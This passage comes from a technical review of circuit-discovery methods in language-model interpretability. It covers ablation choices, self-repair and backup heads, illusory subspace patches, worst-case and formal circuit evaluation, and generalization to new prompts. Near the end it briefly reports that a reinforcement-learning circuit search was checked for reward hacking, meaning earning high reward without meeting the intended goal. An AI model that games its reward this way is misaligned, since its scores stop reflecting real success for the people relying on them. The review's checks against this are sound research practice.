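One concern about optimal ablation is that the fitted constants could produce the behavior by themselves. If so, random sets of edges should also do well. On IOI, random circuits of 400 to 500 edges had an average loss of 2.72 under optimal ablation, compared with 0.18 for an optimized circuit. On Greater-Than, the losses were 0.90 and 0.03. The constants were fitted for only 200 training batches instead of the usual 10,000, though a smaller check suggested that longer fitting would not help the random circuits much. Constants clearly cannot make an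 arbitrary part of GPT-2 small do the task. They might still compensate when a circuit lacks only one or two important heads, since it then needs much less help, but random circuits do not test this.

Li and Janson also support their method with a comparison to manual circuits. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had 29% lower loss than the manual IOI circuit and 42% lower loss than the manual Greater-Than circuit. Under the other methods, circuits smaller than the manual ones had 70% to 85% lower loss. Li and Janson assume the manual circuits are roughly right and conclude that spoofing inflates their losses under the other methods. But the gap would also narrow under optimal ablation if its constants were making up for parts that the manual circuits lack.

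How much a constant can help with the task depends on how it is fitted. Li and Janson use one constant per node, because a separate constant for each edge would add many more parameters and arguably some computing capacity. They also restrict a head's constant to directions in which the head can write. Mueller and colleagues stop fitting when the loss on a separate set of prompts no longer improves, which protects against memorizing the training prompts, but the constants could still help with the task in general. They also minimize the model's prediction error, whereas Li and Janson minimize the distance from the original model's output. A constant fitted to reduce errors could improve on the original model instead of preserving its behavior.

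*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) uses a similar best-case standard to shrink networks. It scores each unit by the estimated rise in loss from replacing it with the best constant, then removes the units with the lowest scores. That suits pruning, which aims to find units the network doesn't need. But circuit studies aim to explain what a unit does in the original network, and a unit can contribute to that network's computation even when a constant approximates its contribution well.

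Other researchers use a worst-case standard. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which splits weight matrices into simpler parts, counts a part as unimportant only if the output stays the same however much of it is ablated. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) makes this test stricter by using gradient ascent to search for the combination of partial ablations that does the most damage. An unchanged output is convincing evidence that a component is unimportant under a worst-case standard. Under a best-case standard, a small loss is weaker evidence of this, but a large loss is good evidence that the component matters, because no constant could replace it.

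### One edge in the X-Proportion model

Avoiding spoofing does not settle which information the circuit has to supply. Miller and colleagues showed this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Because the algorithm is known in advance, it should be possible to say exactly which edges belong to the circuit.

The X-Proportion model computes the fraction of characters up to each position that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The first MLP layer marks which characters are "x", and the attention head in the second layer averages those marks over the positions up to the current one. The head selects those positions using position information from an edge that runs directly from the input. The edge also carries the characters, but the head uses only their positions.

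Suppose a researcher resamples this edge from the corrupted input z, w, w, y, x. The characters change but their positions don't, so the head receives the same positional information and the output stays the same. Resample ablation therefore leaves the edge out of the circuit. Zero ablation erases the positional information the head needs to count the right characters, so the edge must stay in the circuit.

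Conmy and colleagues had tested three discovery methods on this model and on Reverse, another Tracr model, which outputs its input in reverse order. Besides ACDC, they tested subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the nodes, and head importance scoring, which estimates each node's effect from gradients. All three used or approximated resample ablation, but the answer key listed the edges needed under zero ablation. In X-Proportion, the edge from the input to the head has no effect under resampling, which gave no grounds for ranking it above edges that the model never uses, so each method appeared to have missed part of the circuit.

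Miller and colleagues scored the methods against the edges needed under resample ablation instead, and all three recovered the circuits perfectly. But they had also changed subnetwork probing and head importance scoring to select edges. Both methods originally selected nodes, and Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between two selected nodes as part of the circuit, even if that edge did nothing. The change probably accounts for some of the improvement in those two methods. ACDC already selected edges, so its improvement is the clearest evidence that the original answer key had lowered the scores.

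Optimal ablation would not settle whether the edge belongs in the circuit. A constant fitted separately at each position could supply the positional information, making the edge unnecessary, but a single constant for all positions could not. Li and Janson used separate constants for most positions when ablating single components, and one constant for all positions when evaluating circuits.

### Circuits with nothing in them

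A replacement can also leave so much in place that no circuit is needed. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer that reads numerical data and writes a formula to fit it. For each operator, such as sine or addition, they searched for the smallest set of heads and MLP layers that would still make the model write that operator when the rest were replaced.

With mean ablation, the circuits for addition and multiplication were empty. These operators are overrepresented in the data, and the model defaults to them even when every component is set to its average activation. The empty circuit therefore met the search's faithfulness threshold. Normalized faithfulness would have revealed the problem, because its denominator would have been close to zero.

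For these two operators, van Breda and Acar switched to corrupted inputs in which another operator replaces the target, but this helped only partly. With every component replaced, addition was the model's top choice 16% of the time, down from 93%, but it was still among the top three 99% of the time. Multiplication was always in the top three. In the search that judged circuits by accuracy, a circuit had to match the full model on the top three choices as well as the top one, and the empty circuit already nearly matched it on the top three.

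They still recommend mean ablation for other operators, and the results for sine show why. Replacing everything with means lowered top-three accuracy on sine from 100% to 0%, while resampling left it at 24%. Mean ablation also produced smaller circuits in six of eight comparisons across four operators, and more of its circuits passed their tests. But smaller circuits are not necessarily better, because a mean taken over ordinary equations can include equations with the target operator, so the replacement may supply some of what the circuit would otherwise have to compute.

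### What a reporting standard can settle

Researchers could avoid much of this confusion by reporting the replacement value, where it came from, and the claim it is meant to test. For a mean, they should report the number and type of prompts and whether the average pools positions. For a resampled activation, they should report how they paired the prompts. For a fitted constant, they should report what loss it minimizes, whether it varies by position, and whether the evaluation uses new prompts. They should also report the score with everything ablated, since it would immediately reveal an empty circuit. With these details, a reader could have seen that the Tracr methods and their answer key used different definitions.

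There is no such standard for deciding whether working out positions is part of computing the proportion of x's. Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task", and each version of the X-Proportion circuit is correct for the task its ablation defines. Because the model is compiled, a researcher can read its program to see what each version leaves out. A trained language model has no program to check against, so its circuit can omit anything that stays constant across the source prompts without anyone noticing.

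## Can an intervention hide or create an effect?

Ablation results are easy to interpret if the rest of the network behaves as it did before, but often it doesn't. When a researcher removes a component that matters, later components may compensate, so the output hardly changes. Patching can cause the opposite error by changing the output through a route that the network does not normally use.

### When later layers make up for the loss

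An early example is the IOI circuit, where backup heads take over when researchers ablate the name movers. Wang and colleagues found that four of the eight backup heads already behave much like name movers when nothing is ablated. Of the other four, two copy both names equally, one favors the wrong name, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 small had learned to tolerate missing parts because it was trained with dropout.

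McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is the change in that logit after replacing the layer's output with one from another prompt and letting the later layers recompute. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer also disrupts the layers that rely on it, which should make the total effect at least as large.

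The later layers compensated in two ways. In the examples the study shows in detail, one later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one was ablated, which McGrath and colleagues named the hydra effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation, almost all of which came from MLP layers. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

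### Single heads, and the part played by normalization

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead of whole layers, and used general text instead of factual prompts. Their models included members of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They define:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has compensated for part of the loss, and this self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

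Some of this repair involves no later head or MLP. Before a model converts the residual stream to logits, layer normalization divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every other component's contribution grows. If only normalization follows the head, then:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

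Here S and S′ are the divisors before and after ablation, and "logit" is the original logit. If the logit is 10, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 loss. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

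Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to remove extreme values. They also describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which would be a smaller amount when self-repair makes up for only part of the direct effect.

Some compensation for ablation may be part of a model's ordinary processing, unlike repair through normalization, which looks like a side effect of the ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that even without ablation, layers in five of seven open model families partly reversed what the previous layer had written, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly.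 When they removed the output, the next layer could even write in its direction, most strongly in early layers. A layer that adjusts to its predecessor in this way will hide part of an ablation's effect, though Patrawala and colleagues caution that the response to complete removal may have a separate cause. They found no such pattern in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the IOI backup heads.

### Components that push against the right answer

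Wang and colleagues speculate that the IOI circuit's two negative name movers hedge the model's prediction to avoid large losses when it is wrong. A circuit that omits these heads can score higher than the full model. Suppose the name movers contribute 5 to the logit difference and the negative heads contribute −2, so the full model scores 3. A circuit with only the name movers scores 5, or 167% of the full model's score.

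Two omissions can also cancel out. If the circuit also lacks helpful heads that contribute 2, it scores 3, which is 100% of the full model's score. This may be why the naive IOI circuit, which has no negative or backup heads, came closer to the full model's score than the published circuit did.

Negative components can hide the importance of the components they oppose. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds x to a logit, and a later component that depends on it subtracts 0.7x. Ablating the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. They traced much of the final MLP layers' compensation for ablations to small sets of neurons that behave this way. The neurons differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

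### Why testing one component at a time fails

Redundancy causes problems even without normalization or negative heads. Suppose component B is an OR gate with inputs A₁ and A₂, and the logit difference is 3 when B is active and 0 when it isn't.

| Removed | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| A₁ | 3 |
| A₂ | 3 |
| A₁ and A₂ | 0 |

When either of two components is enough to produce a behavior, removing just one from the full model has no effect. A method that tests each component this way drops both, and the resulting circuit scores 0. ACDC makes its removals permanent, so it drops whichever component it tests first and keeps the other. Its circuit is perfectly faithful but contains only half of the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this kind of redundancy overdetermination, and it is also one reason a behavior can have several valid circuits.

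Removing components in pairs would expose this gate, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and about 528 million pairs of edges. Testing every pair would also still miss redundancy among three components. Researchers therefore choose which sets to ablate, as in the completeness test for the IOI circuit. They can also ablate the known components and repeat the search on the damaged model, which is how Wang and colleagues found the backup heads.

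Whether a backup head belongs in the circuit depends on the claim being made. A head that moves names only after an ablation arguably doesn't belong if the claim is about how the intact model chooses "Mary", but it does if the claim is about what must be removed to stop the behavior. The IOI backups are not a separate kind of head, however. Rushing and Nanda report that they also move names in other text without any ablation, and that they start doing so on IOI prompts when given the residual stream that the name movers read.

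Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about circuit discovery despite self-repair. Circuit discovery only requires deciding whether each component belongs in the circuit, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that partial repair rarely hides them. That argument does not apply to borderline components, or to narrow tasks like IOI where the repair can be almost complete.

### Patching in both directions

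Heimersheim and Nanda pointed out that corrupting components exposes AND gates and restoring them exposes OR gates. Searching in both directions therefore takes less compute than testing sets of components. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) turned this into a discovery method in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They add an ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute independently, so searching in either direction finds all of them.

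One method runs two searches, one that corrupts edges and one that restores them, then keeps the same number of edges from each and compares the results. Edges found only by corrupting are labeled AND, those found only by restoring OR, and those found by both ADDER. The method also combines the two objectives in one search to find a single, more complete circuit.

Chen and colleagues tested the combined search with ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on three tasks in GPT-2 small, using circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the circuits it found did more damage to the model than removing circuits of equal size found by corrupting alone. The difference was largest for EAP, which estimates each edge's effect separately. Both kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, so faithfulness alone would give a researcher no reason to prefer the more complete one.

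A circuit can pass the test of necessity while missing one input to an AND gate, because removing the other input is enough to disable the gate. A circuit can similarly pass the test of sufficiency while missing an input to an OR gate, so using both tests guards against both omissions.

The evidence for the labels is weaker. On the IOI task, removing a second AND edge did little further damage and removing a second ADDER edge did much more, as the definitions predict. Removing one OR edge also did little, but this partly follows from the labeling, since an edge counts as OR only if the corrupting search left it out. The labels also depend on matching the sizes of the two circuits, because if one is much larger, some of its ADDER edges will be mislabeled. More encouragingly, the OR gates found with ACDC mostly joined heads that Wang and colleagues had assigned the same function, whereas the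 AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

### How patching can create an effect

Researchers can patch part of an activation instead of all of it. Many suspect that models represent features as directions in the space of activations, so they change only the amount of an activation that lies along one direction. For a unit vector v:

patched activation = h + (p′ − p)v

Here h is the original activation, p is its projection on v, and p′ is the projection of the activation from the other prompt. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a v for which this patch changes the output as intended.

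Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching activations along a direction v can succeed even if the model does not use v. The patch works only if activations along v differ between the two prompts and changing them can affect the output. An optimized v can combine two unrelated directions that each supply one of these properties. The *disconnected* direction differs between the prompts, but nothing downstream responds to it. The *dormant* direction could change the output, but it has the same value on both prompts.

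Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input. An input x produces the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal, the first is disconnected, and the second is dormant.

Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0):

1. The two hidden activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1).
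2. Their projections on v are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the difference is 4/√2.
3. Multiplying this difference by v gives (2, 2, 0), and adding that to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The network behaves exactly as if its input were 5, although the patch did not change the unit that carries the input. The difference in the disconnected unit activated the dormant one.

This can happen in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each one has 3,072 hidden neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activations are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues tested the MLP in layer 8 on the IOI task. It lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers, which use that signal. They used DAS to look for a direction that carries the signal, both in this MLP and in the residual stream after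 layer 8, and tested the results on new names and templates. The table gives the average percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

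In the residual stream, where "connected" means readable by the name movers' queries, patching the direction, its connected part alone, or the whole activation has a similar effect. In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect after the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones. A similar pattern appeared when GPT-2 XL was made to give the wrong location for a landmark.

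### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that comparing a direction with its connected part can lead researchers to reject a correct explanation. In the three-unit network, the correct direction is (0, 0, 1) and its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the connected part moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the intended change.

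This result depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues define the test as patching along the line that the connected part spans, which requires a unit vector. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss worse, but it brings the output to 5. The illusory direction then passes too, because its connected part lies on the same line, so the comparison cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues had called the toy distinction artificial, since rotating the axes of the hidden layer makes the illusory direction look like the faithful one.

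Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment on GPT-2 and got the intended answer from about 70% of patches in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They consider 4% a failure to find anything. They also criticize the use of percentage changes in logit difference, because a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer. But the IOI prompts start from a logit difference of about 3.5, so a 46.7% reduction is a substantial shift for one component, even if it rarely changes the answer. Their stronger objection is that the factual recall experiment fitted and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so a direction may only produce one particular answer.

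The remaining disagreement is about how to interpret the MLP direction. Wu and colleagues consider it a real fact about the geometry of the model's representations. For example, the MLP could contain two signals that normally cancel, and the patch would separate them. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they doubt that strong signals would cancel so exactly in many layers. The result with random weights supports them, because DAS can find such a direction even when the MLP has learned nothing. On either interpretation, the intact MLP contributes little to the task, so a successful patch is not a reason to add the MLP to the circuit.

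Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because at a given position all information from earlier layers must pass through it. They also recommend evidence beyond a change in the output. They showed that the S-inhibition heads write to their residual stream direction, and that this direction is close to the one that most shifts the name movers' attention between the two names (cosine similarity 0.78).

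## Does the circuit hold beyond the examples and the score used to find it?

Researchers usually test a circuit on the same kind of prompts they used to find it, and often with the same score that guided the search. The circuit may not describe the model on other inputs, depending on how they chose the prompts. The score's value as evidence also depends on what they had already seen when they chose it.

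### How the choice of prompts can favor a circuit

Researchers need many prompts that pose the same problem, so they usually write a template and fill in the blanks. If the model uses a component only for other wordings, removing that component never affects the score. The search therefore leaves it out of the circuit, and a test on the same template cannot show that it is missing.

Researchers may also keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. This is reasonable because a model that cannot do a task has no successful mechanism to find. CircuitKIT, the library from Seth and colleagues, grades a dataset before the search, partly on whether the model answers correctly often enough. But a faithful circuit should reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its successes. If researchers drop the prompts that the model gets wrong, a component that causes those mistakes looks useless,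 and the score does not penalize a circuit for answering those prompts correctly when the model does not.

Hand-matched corrupted prompts can also make a circuit look more complete than it is. Information that both prompts share, such as the store and the flowers in an IOI pair, stays available to the circuit even if the circuit lacks the components that supply it.

Matching can also shrink the dataset, since both prompts in a pair need the same number of tokens. When Seth and colleagues looked for a circuit behind a chat model's refusals of harmful requests, their filter dropped 69 of 334 pairs because the lengths did not match, so the circuit's scores do not cover those requests.

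Researchers often explain a component by showing the few examples on which its behavior is clearest. Those examples can suggest a simple function that the component does not have.

### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

A well-known case comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). BERT is a 2018 Google language model that represents each sentence as a list of numbers, called an embedding. For neurons in BERT's last layer, the researchers listed the ten dataset sentences that activated each neuron most.

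In questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked what a particular song meant. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each dataset alone suggested a clear interpretation, but the three interpretations had nothing in common.

Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were random or a neuron's top examples. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. Across four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Both annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets of top examples for random directions in the embedding space. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents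 anything in particular.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of the embeddings. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction in one dataset are therefore often similar to one another, but a second dataset has a different group of similar sentences furthest along the same direction. They recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. This also applies to attention heads, since a head that copies names in IOI prompts may do something else in other text.

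### The worst cases among a million prompt pairs

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, 2024) tested the published IOI, docstring and Greater-Than circuits for failures that an average score can hide. For each task, they combined 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts into a million pairs. They resample-ablated the edges outside the circuit and measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's.

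In the main experiment, any clean prompt could be paired with any corrupted prompt for the same task. The original datasets are stricter. The two prompts in an IOI pair have the same place and object, those in a docstring pair differ only in the parameter names in the documentation, and those in a Greater-Than pair share the event and the century. A second experiment used the original pairing.

| Circuit | Pairing | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Worst |
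|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Original | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Original | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | Free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-Than | Original | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Free pairing is a reasonable test of the published explanation of IOI because that explanation involves only names, so changing the place or the object should not matter. It tests the circuit more harshly, since the original search held the place and object fixed.

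Some of the free-pairing scores also do not fit the top outputs that the paper lists for the ten worst IOI pairs. For one pair with a KL of 13.35, the circuit and the full model both rank "Erica" first, and the full model strongly favors it. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so the circuit's top token must have a probability of at least about 1 in 50,000. If the full model is nearly certain of that same token, the KL cannot be much above 11. The outputs listed for the original pairing do fit their scores, so those results are safer evidence.

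Under the original pairing, the IOI circuit usually stays fairly close to the model, and 99% of pairs score below 2.5. But its worst score is about 15 times the mean, and the prompts on which it does badly look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The full model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob" with high confidence.

The circuit seems to do particularly badly on prompts with romantic objects. Seven of the ten worst pairs listed for the original pairing involve a "kiss" or a "necklace", two of the dataset's eight objects. Under free pairing, six of the ten worst pairs do, but four of those six repeat a single clean prompt. The other four pairs involve a basketball. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the freely paired prompts by object, the circuit again did especially badly on "kiss" and "necklace" in the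 highest percentiles. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when a romantic object appears, but they did not test this. The circuit could also fail on many objects outside these eight.

The docstring circuit's failures are less clear, and the researchers could not confirm a general explanation for them. Under free pairing, seven of the ten worst pairs share one corrupted prompt, whose function has a parameter named "file". In all seven, the circuit outputs "file", although the word does not appear in the clean prompt.

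The Greater-Than circuit is more robust. Even in its ten worst free pairings, its top answer matches the full model's. The worst scores occur when the clean prompt has a late year such as 1694, which leaves few valid completions, and the corrupted prompt has a year ending in 01, which allows almost any. Under the original pairing, the circuit's top answer in the ten worst cases is always a valid year. Its worst score is 8.5 standard deviations above the mean, close to the docstring circuit's 9.2, but the mean and the spread are so small that the failure is minor. Distance from the mean is therefore a poor measure of how serious a failure is.

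### How many prompts a worst-case claim needs

The worst score in a sample is only a lower bound on the worst possible score, since a larger sample might contain a worse one. But a sample can give an upper bound on a high percentile. For the 95th percentile, n independent prompt pairs are drawn and their KL scores sorted from low to high. The bound is the score at rank ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where p = 0.95, ε is a small safety margin chosen before sampling, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

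This score is too low to be an upper bound only if at least that many sampled scores fall below the true percentile. Each score does so with probability p, so the binomial distribution gives the probability that the bound holds:

P(bound holds) = F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p) ≥ 1 − exp(−2nε²)

Here F(k; n, p) is the probability of at most k successes in n trials. Setting the right-hand side equal to the desired confidence δ and solving for n gives a sufficient sample size:

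n = ln(1 / (1 − δ)) / (2ε²)

For the 95th percentile with a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this formula requires 14,979 pairs, while the exact binomial calculation requires only 1,282. More extreme percentiles need far more data. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with a margin of 0.0005 and 99.9% confidence takes 31,236 pairs by the exact calculation.

The million pairs in the main experiment reuse the same 2,000 prompts, so they are not independent. The researchers suggest conservatively treating the pairs as 1,000 samples, which gives about 92% confidence for the 95th percentile with a margin of 0.01. The guarantee also covers only the distribution the prompts came from. For example, pairs drawn from a dataset with eight objects provide no bound for prompts with a ninth object, no matter how many pairs are drawn.

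### New versions of the task

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, changed the IOI prompts so that discarding the repeated name no longer works. In the DoubleIO variant, the sentence "Mary was happy" comes before John gives the gift, so both names occur twice. TripleIO adds another sentence about Mary, so her name occurs three times. GPT-2 small still ranks "Mary" above "John" in both variants, though by a smaller margin.

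The table compares logit differences for the full model, the original circuit, and an extended circuit that the researchers built for each variant. They used 200 prompts of each type.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness | Extended circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | | |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 | 0.77 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

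The original circuit does better than the full model on DoubleIO prompts, where both names are repeated, even though these prompts should make it fail. This happens because of how the circuit is tested. The published circuit specifies token positions and lets the duplicate token heads receive information only from the second "John", so mean ablation removes the matching information from the second "Mary". The circuit therefore detects only John's repetition, steers away from John, and outputs "Mary". In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the two repeated names, but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".

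Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after their label for the second mention of the subject. It does not occur on the original prompts, where only John's name is repeated, so no test on those prompts could have detected it. Applying the circuit to a new prompt requires deciding which name is the subject, and on these variants that decision reveals the answer.

Restoring the paths from the second "Mary" brought the circuit closer to the model. This added 10 edges for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO to the original 110, with no new heads. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. Their method partly guarantees that every edge is reused, because they started from the original circuit and added to it. The evidence that the heads are reused is stronger, because a fresh round of path patching again identified the same name movers and S-inhibition heads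 as the most important. The extended circuits still miss more than a fifth of the model's logit difference.

CircuitKIT offers a similar transfer test. It divides a circuit's faithfulness on a related task by its faithfulness on the original task, and it pairs IOI with a two-sentence version. By that ratio, Nainani and colleagues' original circuit would score 1.29 / 0.90, or about 1.4, on DoubleIO. The circuit matches the model less closely on DoubleIO than on IOI, since 1.29 is further from 1 than 0.90 is, but a reader might take the high ratio for excellent transfer. The distance from 1 on each task is therefore more informative than the ratio.

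A transfer test also requires a circuit that works on the prompts used to find it. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, an EAP circuit with 5% of GPT-2's edges, found on ABBA prompts, had a faithfulness of −0.12 on ABBA prompts and 0.20 on BABA prompts. Both scores are so poor that we can learn little from their difference about how the circuit generalizes.

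### Agreement on familiar inputs only

A simplified description of a model can match the model almost perfectly on familiar inputs because those inputs do not require the parts the description leaves out. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with small transformers trained to match brackets. The training sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep.

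Researchers simplified one attention layer by keeping only the few directions along which its queries and keys varied most. With four directions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on bracket arrangements from training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The simplification seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the model needed on harder sequences.

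The researchers also simplified the layer by making it attend only to its highest-scoring token instead of spreading its attention. This version matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better than it on sequences nested more than 10 deep. A simplification that passes one test on unfamiliar inputs can therefore still fail another.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java functions. With simplified attention heads, the models matched the original predictions less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, even counting only characters that the original models predicted correctly. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head, which resembled an induction head, reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. Deeper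 nesting within Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

These experiments simplified single components of small models, so they do not measure how often whole circuits fail on new inputs. They do show how a search that keeps only the strongest contributors could remove a component that contributes little on the discovery prompts but is essential on others.

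### Proof in place of sampling

Testing more inputs can never rule out a failure on the next one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit stays close to the model throughout a region of inputs. For every input z within a set distance of a given example, they require:

‖C(z) − M(z)‖ ≤ δ

where C(z) and M(z) are the outputs of the circuit and the full model, and δ is the largest difference allowed. To check this, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. A verification program then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ in the region. The search removes a component only if the proof still succeeds without it.

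On four image datasets, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits that met the limit on sampled inputs also met it throughout the region. The certified circuits always did, by construction, and were only slightly larger, but finding them took between 3 and 50 minutes on average instead of a fraction of a second.

The same approach can cover the choice of replacement activations. Hadad and colleagues took circuits found with zero or mean ablation and let the components outside the circuit take any activations that nearby inputs could produce. Only 33% to 63% of these circuits stayed within the limit.

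All of these networks were small vision models. Verification does not yet scale to current language models, and the guarantee covers only small changes to given images. Replacing "drink" with "kiss" in a prompt is a different kind of change, so such a guarantee would not establish whether the IOI circuit works on prompts with romantic objects.

### Fitting the circuit to the score

Testing a circuit on new prompts is especially important when researchers search for it using the same score they later report. The search will find edges that serve the task, but it may also find some that just happen to improve the score on the prompts used in the search.

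*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trains a policy, a small network that decides which edges to remove from GPT-2 small, by rewarding it for small circuits that stay above a faithfulness target. Faithfulness is 1 − KL / KL₀, where KL₀ is the divergence with every edge cut. Khadka reports the results using the same score. Each behavior has twenty prompt pairs. In the comparison with other methods, the policy makes sixteen attempts, and Khadka keeps the most faithful one.

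Keeping the best of many attempts raises the reported score even if all are equally good. Suppose sixteen equally good circuits have scores that differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest will be about 0.035 above the average, and this advantage will disappear on new prompts. Choosing a threshold has a similar effect. Khadka runs ACDC with three thresholds and reports the smallest circuit that reaches a faithfulness of 0.9, so a circuit that barely passes by luck can become the reported result.

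Khadka recognizes the danger of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without achieving the intended goal, and checks for it in three ways:

- **Known components.** The circuit should contain the components that earlier researchers identified by hand. For six behaviors that the policy had not trained on, the circuits contained all or nearly all of them.
- **Necessity.** With the circuit removed from the model, faithfulness fell to between −0.05 and 0.04.
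- **Specificity.** A random set of the same number of edges should fail. These sets scored 0.00.

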